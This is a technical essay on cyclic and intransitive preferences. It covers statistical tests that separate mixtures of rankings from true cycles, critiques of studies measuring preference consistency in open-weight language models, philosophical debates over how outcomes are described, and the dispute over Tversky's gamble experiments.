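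If an agent uses a different ranking for each wording of a prompt, an analyst can separate the rankings by looking at one wording at a time. That doesn't work here, because the agent switches between rankings under a single prompt and the record contains only the combined choices.

A mixture can produce only limited majorities, and the limit is easy to derive. In any single ranking, at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" are true, because all three together would be a cycle. The average number of true statements across the rankings therefore can't exceed 2 either, whatever their number and weights:

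P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The same reasoning in the other direction gives a lower limit of 1. This bound is known as the triangle inequality. Condorcet's example, with three rates of 2/3, reaches the upper limit of 2.

For a list of up to five options, the choice rates fit some mixture of rankings if and only if every triple satisfies the triangle inequality in both directions. For longer lists this condition is still necessary, but Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) explain in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* that further conditions are needed, so choice rates that satisfy the inequality on every triple might still not fit any mixture.

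Condorcet's mixture satisfies the triangle inequality but violates weak stochastic transitivity. The reverse happens when an agent chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. The majority preferences are transitive, but C beats A 40% of the time, so the rates around the cycle sum to 2.2, which no mixture of rankings can produce. An agent with a single ranking could still produce these rates if it made mistakes on 10% of choices for each of the first two pairs and 40% for the third.

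| How the agent chooses | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per option, with the same independent noise for all | Always | Always | Always |
| One score per option, with independent bell-curve noise that is wider for some | Always | Can fail | Always |
| One ranking, with error rates below half that differ between pairs | Always | Can fail | Can fail |
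| A mixture of rankings | Can fail | Can fail | Always |

An agent whose majorities form a cycle and whose rates clearly exceed the bound matches none of these descriptions. If the cycle also persists when the order and wording change, it is a stable cycle.

### Testing the bound on real counts

Suppose an analyst asks about each pair 20 times, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in 18 trials each. Each rate is 0.9, so they sum to 2.7. Under the bound, a mixture of orderings would produce these results in at most 40 of the 60 trials on average, and the chance of 54 or more is at most about 3 in 100,000. Sampling error is therefore not a plausible explanation for the cycle.

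If each option instead beats the next in 14 of 20 trials, the rates are 0.7 and the sum is 2.1. This is above the bound, but Condorcet's mixture would produce at least 42 wins in 60 trials about a third of the time. To reject a mixture at the 5% level, the analyst needs at least 47 wins out of 60, an average of 78%. An agent whose true rates are all 0.7 breaks the bound, but an 80% chance of detecting this would require about 400 trials per pair.

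These calculations assume that the analyst chose the triple in advance. Someone who searches 19,600 triples for the largest sum will find some high ones by luck, and may even find one that had a probability of 3 in 100,000 for any given triple. The simple remedy is to ask the three questions again and count only the new answers.

The sum also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is. For a model that answers with a single letter, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. Three rates of 0.7 would each rise to about 0.84, and their sum would rise from 2.1 to 2.5. At a temperature of zero the model always gives its most likely answer, so any cycle has a sum of 3. This sum is not evidence against a mixture at the original temperature, because a temperature of zero removes the randomness that would reveal the mixture. Analysts should therefore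 run the test at the temperature people use when they run the model.

### Intransitivity in seven open-weight models

Chawla and colleagues' study, which found the cycle between the athlete, the executive and the old woman, is the most detailed on mixtures in language models. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on their four lists (jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes). They first checked whether one ranking with noise could explain the choices, and then whether several rankings explained them better.

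To answer the first question, Chawla and colleagues ordered the items by average win rate. For every triple in that order, they measured how far the first item's win rate over the third fell below the larger of the other two rates. If the first beats the second 90% of the time, the second beats the third 90% of the time, and the first beats the third 60% of the time, the shortfall is 30 percentage points. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the average shortfall should be zero apart from sampling error.

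To find out how much shortfall sampling error would produce, they fitted a curve that gives the choice rate for any gap between two items' average win rates. The curve can have any shape that never falls. They used it to simulate 1,000 datasets with the same number of trials as the real one. The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task.

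They then repeated the test separately for each of the four wordings in each of the two orders, which rules out a cycle created by pooling different prompts. In all eight conditions, the shortfall remained larger than in the simulations for every combination reported. The difference was always significant at the 5% level, and most p-values were the smallest that 1,000 simulations allow. The median excess over the simulations ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas.

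The control for labels is weaker. The published procedure draws two random letters for each pair of items and keeps them for every wording and order of that pair. If a model tends to choose the letter K, an item labelled K has an advantage in every trial of that comparison, and swapping positions doesn't remove it. Across many pairs, these advantages act like random changes to the log-odds, which can violate strong transitivity and even create cycles. Drawing new letters for every trial would have solved this problem. Evidence from other models suggests that label effects are usually small, but Chawla and colleagues didn't test for them separately.

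The result also covers fewer explanations than the study claims. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but they use "random utility models" to mean models with independent noise from one distribution. Economists use the term for any model in which an agent draws a new set of scores each time it chooses, even if the noise is correlated or differs between options. Each draw ranks the options, so this wider class includes every mixture of rankings.

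Consider three dice with each number on two faces. The first has 2, 4 and 9, the second has 1, 6 and 8, and the third has 3, 5 and 7. All three average 5 and the rolls are independent, yet the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. An agent that scored three options by rolling these dice would have cyclic preferences, choosing each option over the next about 56% of the time, and economists would still describe it with a random utility model.

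The test therefore gives strong evidence against a single ranking with equal noise, but not against one with unequal noise, and it doesn't show how many of the violations are cycles. The curve is also an approximation that works best when the items' scores are close together, so an excess of 0.02 points deserves little weight.

### How many rankings?

Chawla and colleagues think the inconsistencies come from multiple rankings. Language models learn from the writing of millions of people with incompatible values, and developers then train them on feedback from many annotators. They see the result as a "parliament of thoughts" rather than a single agent with stable preferences.

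The study's mixture model has up to five sets of scores, each defining a ranking. In each trial, it draws one set according to fixed weights. It then chooses by coin flip with a probability that depends on the set, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry rule. The fitting procedure favours fewer rankings unless the data support more. The study reports an effective number of rankings, which is 2 if two rankings have equal weight and about 1.4 if their weights are 90% and 10%.

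| Model | Moral dilemmas: excess shortfall (points) | Moral dilemmas: effective rankings | City populations: excess shortfall (points) | City populations: effective rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
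| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.9 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

People's answers to the moral dilemmas split into three rankings. The largest, with a weight of 59%, favours saving children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favours saving doctors, executives and others of high status. Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking, which resembles the largest human one (rank correlation 0.68). Gemma 3 12B's rankings make less sense. For example, one favours sparing a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a stroller.

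To check that the extra rankings weren't fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues removed all the data for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and predicted the missing choices. They repeated this until every pair had been left out once. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. They attribute the small gains on jokes and cities to the language models having close to one effective ranking on those tasks. That explanation doesn't fit OLMo 3 7B, which has 4.9 effective rankings on cities.

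Better prediction supports the mixture over a single ranking, but not over other explanations. A model with a cyclic part, or one that compares options on several dimensions, might predict the missing choices just as well, but the study tested neither. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether there are multiple rankings or just noise that is correlated between items, and that nothing outside the choices confirms that the rankings exist. They suggest looking for the rankings in the models' reasoning or internal activity. They also fitted the mixture to choices pooled across all wordings and orders, so some of the rankings may come from particular wordings or orders.

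The higher counts are uncertain. In tests on simulated data, the procedure worked well for up to four rankings but less well for five, and several estimates are close to the limit of five. Four fits also failed standard convergence checks, including the one for Qwen 2.5 14B on moral dilemmas. Because the simulated data came from mixtures, the simulation tests don't show how many rankings the procedure would report for an agent with a genuine cycle.

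The two halves of the study agree less closely than its conclusion suggests. In eight combinations of model and task, the mixture procedure found only one ranking, yet the shortfall was 1.1 to 7.7 points larger than one ranking with equal noise could explain. The largest gap was for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives. Additional rankings don't account for the inconsistent choices in these eight combinations.

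The triangle inequality may explain this. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time and its answers conflict, the sums exceed 2 and no mixture can reproduce them. Errors that vary from pair to pair, or a preference for certain letters, would have the same effect. Chawla and colleagues don't report testing the bound, although their data would allow it. A test would show whether the cycle between the athlete, the executive and the old woman could come from a mixture.

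### Factual questions as a control

Two of the four tasks have correct answers. If a model's answers rank Denver above Boston in population, Boston above Detroit, and Detroit above Denver, at least one answer is false. The cycle may reflect confusion about the cities, but it can't reflect the model's values, because the questions were not about values. Factual tasks therefore show how much intransitivity an elicitation procedure records when values play no part.

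Four of the seven models effectively had two or more rankings of cities by population. Chawla and colleagues report that the errors were concentrated on particular items. Denver is the nineteenth-largest US city, but two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third among the 50 cities, while the dominant ranking put it forty-first. Triples that included Denver violated strong transitivity more than twice as often as average. Qwen 2.5 14B's rankings differed similarly on Louisville.

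So a mixture of moral outlooks can have the same statistical form as a mixture of incompatible beliefs about Denver. The amount of intransitivity doesn't distinguish them either. Gemma 4 31B's excess shortfall was slightly larger on moral dilemmas than on half-lives (3.3 points against 3.1), while Qwen 2.5 14B's was smaller on moral dilemmas (3.9 against 5.5).

Qwen 3.6 35B, by contrast, was almost perfectly consistent about cities but had an excess of 8.6 points on moral dilemmas. This makes it unlikely that the procedure creates intransitivity on every kind of question. The excess on moral dilemmas could still be an artefact, because a label is unlikely to change a model's choice on questions it can answer reliably, like those about cities.

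The factual questions used as a control should be as difficult as the value questions, but nobody has a way to measure how difficult a moral dilemma is for a model. Questions about half-lives may be harder than the dilemmas, and questions about city populations easier. An auditor can still use factual questions at several levels of difficulty. If cycles are more frequent or stronger on the moral questions than on the factual questions at any level, ordinary confusion is a less likely explanation.

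### A benchmark built on gambles

Song and colleagues tested weak transitivity and the mixture hypothesis directly, using ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models chose between simple gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. The gambles came in five sets of five, all from earlier experiments on whether people's preferences are transitive. The questions appeared in six formats, which varied in whether the probability was a fraction or a percentage and whether the prize had a currency.

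Each set contains ten pairs. The models received every pair in both orders with ten random seeds, for 20 trials per pair and 60,000 in total. They had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason first.

Song and colleagues calculated two Bayes factors for every model, gamble set and format. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The first compared weak stochastic transitivity with a model that allows any choice rates, and the second compared a mixture of rankings with that same model. They counted a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against transitivity and a value above 3.16 as substantial evidence for it.

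Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors fell below 0.316, ten of them for the mixture and one for weak transitivity. All 11 came from models that Meta had trained to chat or follow instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Song and colleagues suggest that this training made the models' answers more variable, but they didn't test this. Six of the 11 involved percentages combined with a dollar sign, although the gambles were the same in every format. A cycle that appears only with a dollar sign looks more like an elicitation artefact than a value.

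The mixture was the best explanation in most cases, and in every case for the base models, which have had no such training. Random choice would produce the same result, so this doesn't establish that language models contain several rankings. If an agent splits its answers evenly on every pair, each sum is 1.5, well inside the triangle inequality. Only about 5% of possible sets of choice rates for five options fit a mixture, so the even split gives the mixture hypothesis a Bayes factor close to 20. The Bayes factor for weak transitivity is about 1, because an even split is as compatible with cyclic majorities as with transitive ones.

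An agent that always picks the first gamble would get the same scores, because the study pooled both orders. The scores therefore don't distinguish an agent with several rankings from one that ignores the gambles. To tell them apart, an analyst could score the two orders separately and add pairs in which one gamble has both the higher prize and the better odds. An agent that doesn't choose the better gamble in such a pair has no ranking worth testing.

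These models rarely had strong cycles on simple gambles, but that doesn't show that their preferences were consistent. The models are also several generations old, and choices between two pairs of numbers may be weak evidence about choices between people or policies.

### From choice rates to values

When the sum is at or below 2, a mixture could explain the cycle, but the agent's preferences may still be cyclic. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but picks the wrong option one time in three. It then chooses each option over the next two times in three. Condorcet's mixture produces the same frequencies, so separate pairwise trials can't distinguish the two agents, however many are run.

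Asking all three questions in one reply might distinguish the two agents. If an agent draws one ranking and keeps it for the whole reply, its three answers will never form a cycle. The agent with cyclic preferences and independent errors will give a cycle in a third of its replies. But a language model can see its earlier answers and may adjust the later ones to match, which would make both agents look consistent.

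A mixture would also not mean that the agent has no values. People who sometimes put the vulnerable first and sometimes put status first are still expressing values, even though no single ranking describes them. It would be a mistake to treat the average as such an agent's view, since opposite rankings can cancel out, just as opposite preferences under two wordings can.

A sum clearly above 2 rules out any mixture whose weights stay the same from pair to pair. The agent's ranking may still depend on the pair, for example if it weighs occupation in one comparison and age in another. Each answer could then be nearly certain, and the sum could approach 3.

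A stable cycle can also come from confusion. Suppose a model says that city A has more people than B, B more than C, and C more than A, giving each answer 95% of the time. It would pass every test for a stable cycle, but nobody would conclude that the cycle reflected its values. Choice rates can show that an agent regularly answers three questions in a cycle, but to find out why, an analyst has to look at what the questions describe.

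## Cycles produced by how the options are described

A traveller goes from city A to B on Monday for a conference, to C on Saturday for a wedding, and home to A on Sunday. Suppose each trip means that the traveller prefers the destination to the city they left. If the options are described only by city, these preferences form a cycle. Including the dates makes A on Monday and A on Sunday separate options. The traveller then prefers A on Sunday to C, C to B, and B to A on Monday, which is an ordinary ranking.

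*[Rough notes, BAIS] Human values and cyclical preferences*, notes on inferring human values from behaviour, uses a trip like this as an example of options described too abstractly. More observations wouldn't reveal the problem, because a traveller with the same calendar every week would repeat the same round trip. The cycle would look stable even though the traveller's preferences are consistent.

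Philosophers call the choice of what counts as a single option the individuation of outcomes. *a confusion about preference orderings*, an online essay about graphs of preferences, points out that anyone drawing such a graph assumes its dots contain everything the agent cares about. If the traveller also cares about money, being in A with $10 and being in A with $7 need separate dots. A reader commenting on the essay suggests that an option is, strictly, a complete history of the world, but that "you get $10" will do if the agent's wish for more money doesn't depend on anything the description leaves out. "City A" fails this standard because the traveller's preference depends on the day.

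### Options that change with the alternative

The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of a dinner guest who sees one apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one. The extra apple reverses the guest's preference between an apple and nothing, which violates most standard conditions for consistent choice. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms.

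*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) describes a cyclic version of the last apple example, which itself involves only a reversal. A host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and keeps the one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but takes the small apple over the big one out of politeness.

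An example from the philosopher John Broome has the same structure. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying would be cowardly. He sees choosing Rome over the mountains as cultured rather than cowardly, so cowardice matters in only one of the three comparisons. If "home without cowardice" and "home with cowardice" are separate options, he ranks the four options in this order: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice.

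The traveller's Monday and Sunday would differ whatever other cities were available, whereas Maurice's two ways of staying at home differ only in what he turned down. Philosophers disagree about whether this sort of difference belongs in an option's description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the dispute with a buyer who compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, see no reason why the buyer's preferences should be transitive. Broome replies that if the comparison changes how the buyer sees a car, the description should include that change, and if it doesn't, the car's desirability should stay the same. He thinks transitivity should hold in both cases.

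### Descriptions that make every cycle disappear

Broome also saw that this reply could excuse too many cycles. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives the example of Herb, an investor whose only goal is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different options, Herb's preferences can also be ranked without a cycle.

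Splitting each option according to its alternative can remove any cycle in the same way. Fifty options become 2,450, each of which appears in exactly one of the 1,225 comparisons, so no set of answers could contain a cycle. As niplav notes, if the options are whole histories of the universe, every behaviour is compatible with maximising expected utility. Such a description also has no predictive value, because a choice in one comparison implies nothing about any other.

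Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Cowardice may be a justifier, since it can make staying at home worse. Someone who wants only a high return has no reason to value a Fiat share differently depending on which other share was on offer, so Herb's cycle remains. Another version of the rule lets the agent distinguish between any two outcomes but requires indifference between them if no justifier exists.

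Both versions need a judgement about which differences are worth caring about. Broome accepts this and uses it against moderate Humeanism, the view that a preference can be irrational only because it conflicts with the agent's other preferences or rests on a false belief. Mamou defends moderate Humeanism by arguing that decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything relevant to the agent, and that choosing this description belongs to a separate theory. But as Filipović points out, the competing share is relevant to Herb. If the agent's own interests determine what belongs in the description, redescribing the options can remove almost any cycle.

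Justifiers are also hard to identify in practice. Filipović imagines a Maurice who would watch a documentary about mountains at home and feel silly because he had turned down a real mountain. To decide whether this feeling is a justifier, an observer must know whether it makes staying at home worse. But that depends on whether Maurice can reasonably care about the feeling, which is what the observer is trying to find out. Without a list of acceptable feelings, it is hard to explain why feeling silly should count when Herb's hatred of certain pairings doesn't.

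James Dreier proposed a test in 1996 that relies on the agent's own preferences instead. If Maurice's ranking of four options is genuine, he must prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. Nobody can offer him that choice, because turning down mountaineering makes staying at home cowardly, but he can imagine it. If he would still choose mountaineering, cowardice doesn't explain his cycle.

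Filipović objects that Herb could easily pass. Mamou objects that some reasonable people would fail, such as Mauricette, who has Maurice's cycle for different reasons. She prefers skiing to staying at home and Rome to skiing, but in Rome she is homesick if she could have stayed at home. She would choose skiing over home whatever else was on offer, so she fails. In her case the option to split is Rome, not home, so an observer needs to know an agent's reasons before choosing the hypothetical question. The test can therefore check a proposed explanation of a cycle, but it can't show that the reason is good.

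Filipović prefers to keep the coarse options and give up transitivity as a universal requirement. On this approach, an option is something an agent can choose, trade and end up with regardless of the alternatives. A description can include history, so $100 received as a gift differs from $100 stolen. It can also include the traveller's dates, but not Maurice's cowardice, so Maurice really has cyclic preferences, and Filipović thinks they may be rational. The rule still requires judgement about what to leave out, but it's easy to apply and doesn't make every cycle disappear.

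### Using known biases to choose a level of detail

The working notes treat the same problem as fitting a model to data. A description of someone's values overfits if it explains each action separately, for example by a desire to raise their left arm by 2 cm on a certain date in a certain place. It underfits if it explains everything they do by a desire for money. Overfitting makes people look more rational than they are, and underfitting makes them look less rational.

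Describing the options in more detail can also make noise look like a preference. In another of the notes' examples, someone hugs a friend at one time and place but not at another. Adding the time and place to the descriptions would remove the inconsistency, but it would also invent a preference about when and where to hug. The person may have been close to the threshold for a hug on both occasions, with nothing in their values to explain the difference.

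The notes suggest choosing a level of detail by looking at behaviour that people already regard as irrational. For example, in scope neglect, people offer about the same amount of money to save a few birds as to save many. This is a mistake if they want to save as many birds as possible, but makes sense if they want a pleasant feeling at low cost. The second description fits their behaviour better, but the notes prefer the first because people widely recognise scope neglect as a bias. The notes compare values to HTTP, the written rules by which browsers and web servers communicate. When a browser breaks the rules, programmers call it a bug in the browser and don't rewrite the rules.

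A good description of someone's values should therefore still show their known biases as inconsistencies. The notes describe two search procedures based on this idea. Both use a learner that takes a record of behaviour and a level of abstraction, from 1 (most abstract) to 0 (most concrete), and returns a set of preferences. The first, lcpf ("lowest complexity perfect fit"), starts at 1, moves towards 0, and stops as soon as the preferences contain all the known biases. This gives the simplest preferences that contain them. The second, hcpf, starts at 0 and moves towards 1, and gives the most complex preferences that contain them.

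Suppose that on cold days a diner chooses soup over salad and curry over soup, and on hot days chooses salad over curry. In the same weather, the diner also chooses a burger over a wrap when the menu calls the meat "75% lean", but the wrap when it calls the same meat "25% fat". The analyst's list of known biases has one entry: people reverse their choices when a label is replaced by an equivalent one.

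| Abstraction | What the description includes | Inconsistencies | Known bias visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A meal" | None, since all the options are the same | No |
| 2/3 | The dish | Soup, salad and curry form a cycle; burger and wrap reverse | Yes |
| 1/3 | The dish and the weather | Burger and wrap reverse | Yes |
| 0 | The dish, the weather and the menu's wording | None | No |

The lcpf procedure stops at 2/3, where the weather still produces a false cycle. The hcpf procedure stops at 1/3, which removes the false cycle but keeps the bias.

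That success depends on the order in which the analyst adds details. If the menu's wording comes before the weather, the levels become the dish, then the dish and wording, then all three. The bias is visible only at the level of the dish, so both procedures stop there and the false cycle remains. Details don't fall on a single scale from abstract to concrete, so an analyst should test each one separately. The analyst should leave out the wording, because including it removes a known bias, and keep the weather, which has no such effect.

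By the notes' own reasoning, keeping the known biases mainly protects against overfitting, not underfitting as they claim, because the most detailed descriptions make biases disappear. To protect against underfitting, an analyst would need a second list, of preferences known to be consistent. For example, an analyst who knew that the diner's tastes were consistent once the weather was taken into account could reject the level of 2/3. The notes mention such a list but don't explain how to recognise which preferences belong on it.

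Both procedures also need a list of biases that the analyst can trust. For people, decades of psychology research provide candidates, though calling them errors still depends on a shared view of what people want. For a learned agent, someone has to build the list, and human biases are only a starting point because a language model may lack some of them and have others.

The easiest cases to judge are those where no plausible value could justify the choice. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, for example, many models almost always picked the first of two portfolios with the same return and risk. Another example is a model that gives cyclic answers about which city has more inhabitants. A description that treats "the portfolio shown first" as a separate option is too detailed, because it would make the order effect look like a preference.

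Such a list can show that a description is too detailed, but it is little help with contested cases. Whether a model should weigh age differently when the alternative is an executive is a moral question, and a bias towards the first option doesn't help to answer it. The notes also raise the question of whether behaviour looks irrational because the agent made an error or because the observer guessed its values wrongly, which behaviour alone can't settle.

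### Details that a prompt leaves out

A short prompt can create this kind of cycle if the agent fills in missing details differently for each pair. Suppose a model always prefers the project that helps more people, and an analyst asks it to compare a clinic, a school and a well in pairs without saying how many people each would serve. The model might choose the clinic over the school because it assumes a busy clinic, the school over the well because it assumes the well serves a few families, and the well over the clinic because it assumes a large well and a small clinic. If every prompt gave the same figures, such as 3,000 people for the clinic, 900 for the well and 400 for the school, the cycle would disappear.

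Language models tend to fill gaps in the information they are given instead of saying that it is missing. In an experiment in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models read an agent's ranking of individual items and had to say which of two bundles the agent would prefer. They answered correctly every time the ranking settled the question, but when it didn't, they almost never said so. In a related task, models sometimes assumed that the question contained a typo.

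Filling gaps can create a cycle only if the assumptions change from pair to pair, as in the example of the clinic. The models in the bundle task usually fell back on a lexicographic rule, which compares options on the most important point first and considers the next only to break a tie. An agent that applies one such rule to every pair ranks the options consistently.

To test for this, an analyst can state the missing details and ask again. The model's explanations of its answers may suggest which details to include, though they may not reflect what drove the choice. Each option needs an identical description in both of its comparisons. If the cycle disappears, the original wording probably covered several different options. An analyst should also try other values for the details, because a model might rank the well first if it served 5,000 people. Three details with two values each make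 eight versions, so the earlier design of 48 prompts per triple grows to 384.

A longer prompt may also break a cycle just because it is different, so the test needs a control. The analyst can add irrelevant details of similar length, such as the colour of the clinic's door. If these remove the cycle as often as adding the number of people served does, the missing information was probably not the cause. The analyst should avoid adding details about the alternative, such as "a clinic that was offered instead of a school", since these would make every cycle disappear.

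The cycle between the athlete, the executive and the old woman is a good candidate for the test. "Male athlete" and "male executive" don't specify an age, so the model could treat the executive as middle-aged in one comparison and close to retirement in the other. Giving the three people ages of 30, 50 and 80 in every prompt would rule that out. If the cycle persisted, the competing rankings that Chawla and colleagues propose could still explain it, as could a value that really does vary from pair to pair.

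Specifying the options in more detail can't remove a cycle like Maurice's, because his reason arises from the comparison itself. An analyst can instead ask a language model Dreier's hypothetical question, in which staying at home wouldn't be cowardly. If the cycle then disappears, the analyst has probably found the reason for it. But in the real choice, staying at home still means turning down the mountains, so someone choosing on Maurice's behalf would still face all three of his original preferences.

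## Whether an agent can have cyclic values

Maurice's preferences remain cyclic even when his options are described carefully, because what matters to him depends on which options he is comparing. Several simple choice rules have the same effect, so an agent that follows one of them can have cyclic preferences even if it never chooses at random.

### Ignoring small differences

The best-known example comes from Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, which describes an experiment with five gambles:

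| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each prize as a number but each chance only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some participants to follow a threshold rule, choosing the gamble with the better chance if the chances differed by more than a certain amount and the one with the larger prize otherwise.

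Suppose someone ignores differences of up to 2/24 in the chance of winning. Gambles a and c differ by 2/24, so this person takes a for its larger prize, and takes c over e for the same reason. But a and e differ by 4/24, which is too much to ignore, so the person takes e over a. The same gambles produce a cycle for any threshold of at least 1/24 and less than 4/24, because differences small enough to ignore individually add up to a difference that is too large to ignore.

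The rule, known as a lexicographic semiorder, can be sensible. Tversky imagines an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. The employer might treat two applicants whose IQ scores differ by less than 3 points as equally intelligent, and hire the more experienced one.

In a pretest, eighteen Harvard students chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and between a and e. Eight of them usually chose the gamble with the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. Tversky invited these eight back for five weekly sessions, in which they chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. For six of the eight, the majority choices formed a cycle, always in the predicted direction. Participant 1, for example, chose a over c 70% of the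 time, c over e 60% of the time, and e over a 85% of the time.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Among the 15 who passed a similar pretest, 31% of triples were intransitive. The best-fitting transitive choice rates would have produced 20%, and the threshold rule would have produced 30%.

An agent can also produce such a cycle without ignoring anything. Suppose it compares two gambles one attribute at a time, gives each difference a weight, and adds up the weights. An advantage of n steps counts for 3n in the prize and n² in the chance of winning. Gambles a and c are two steps apart, so the prize counts for 6 and the chance for 4, and the agent takes a. It takes c over e for the same reason. But a and e are four steps apart, so the prize counts for 12 and the chance for 16, and the agent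 takes e.

Tversky proved that when options differ on three or more attributes, this method guarantees transitive preferences only if every weight is proportional to the size of the difference. Scoring each option as a whole before comparing them always gives transitive preferences. Tversky thought presentation affects which method people use. Voters who hear each candidate's full programme in turn are more likely to score candidates as a whole, while those who hear the candidates debate one issue at a time are more likely to compare them by issue. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) also links scoring options as a whole to transitivity. If language models respond to presentation similarly, a prompt that lists two options' features side by side could produce more cycles than one that describes each option in its own paragraph.

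### The dispute over Tversky's data

Tversky's statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of the eight participants. But the test contained an error, and a 1985 reanalysis by Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found a significant violation for only one. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) made the more fundamental objection that a mixture of rankings could have produced the cyclic majorities.

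They therefore tested whether the choice rates broke the triangle inequality's limit of 2. Participant 1's rates for a, c and e sum to 2.15. That is 43 wins in 60 trials, where a mixture could average 40, so the excess could easily be luck. Participant 3 chose a over d in 12 of 20 trials, d over e in all 20, and e over a in 15, for a sum of 2.35. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all ten pairs together, only participant 3 showed a significant violation (p = 0.01). Even this may be a false alarm, because Tversky had picked the eight participants from a group of 18, and the chance that at least one of 18 people would reach that level by luck is up to about one in six.

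Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used Tversky's gambles with prizes in 2007 dollars, a set of cash gambles with equal expected values, and a set with non-cash prizes such as film rentals. One student significantly exceeded the limit on both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did on the gambles with non-cash prizes. They concluded that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences.

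Their test could easily have missed moderate cycles. They estimate that it would detect about 77% of violations, but this is an average over choice rates drawn at random from all those a mixture can't produce, and many of those rates are far above the limit. A moderate cycle, such as one with rates of 70%, takes about 400 trials per pair to detect reliably, and this experiment had 20.

Cyclic preferences can also produce rates within the limit. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives the example of someone who answers the same three questions in 100 separate blocks. The answers form a cycle in every block, 66 times in one direction and 34 times in the other, so the three rates are 0.66 each and sum to only 1.98.

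Birnbaum recommends asking each question twice in every block and analysing the whole pattern of answers. If preferences stay the same within a block and errors are independent, someone with error rate e will answer the repeated question differently with probability 2e(1 − e). A reversal rate of 32% therefore implies an error rate of 20%, and knowing the error rate lets researchers estimate how often the underlying preferences are cyclic. Nobody can apply this method to Tversky's data, because only the totals survive. Birnbaum nevertheless agrees that the evidence against transitivity is "underwhelming", and an earlier paper, Birnbaum (2010), reports that few people's choices fit any lexicographic semiorder.

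A more recent analysis, *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), is more favourable to Tversky. It combined his data with four replications, for a total of 116 people, and found strong support for a model with cyclic majorities in 35% of them and for a model that exceeds the limit for mixtures in 23%. In most of these cases, weighing differences on each attribute explained the choices better than a threshold did. The gambles were designed to produce cycles, and some of the studies selected participants who seemed likely to have them, so the percentages don't show how common cycles are in general.

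Ranyard and colleagues also used people's choices in one part of a study to predict who would have cyclic majorities in another. They found strong support for a cyclic model in 20 of the 29 people predicted to have such majorities, but in only 5 of 31 others. Most of the cycles are therefore unlikely to be due to chance. A stable mixture of rankings could still explain many of them, because it would produce the same cyclic majorities each time. Only the 23% whose choices favour a model beyond the limit provide evidence against mixtures.

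### Regret and the chance of coming out ahead

Regret can produce a cycle even when every option offers the same prizes with the same chances. Suppose someone draws a red, white or blue ball, each equally likely, and three tickets pay as follows:

| Ticket | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| C | $30 | $10 | $20 |

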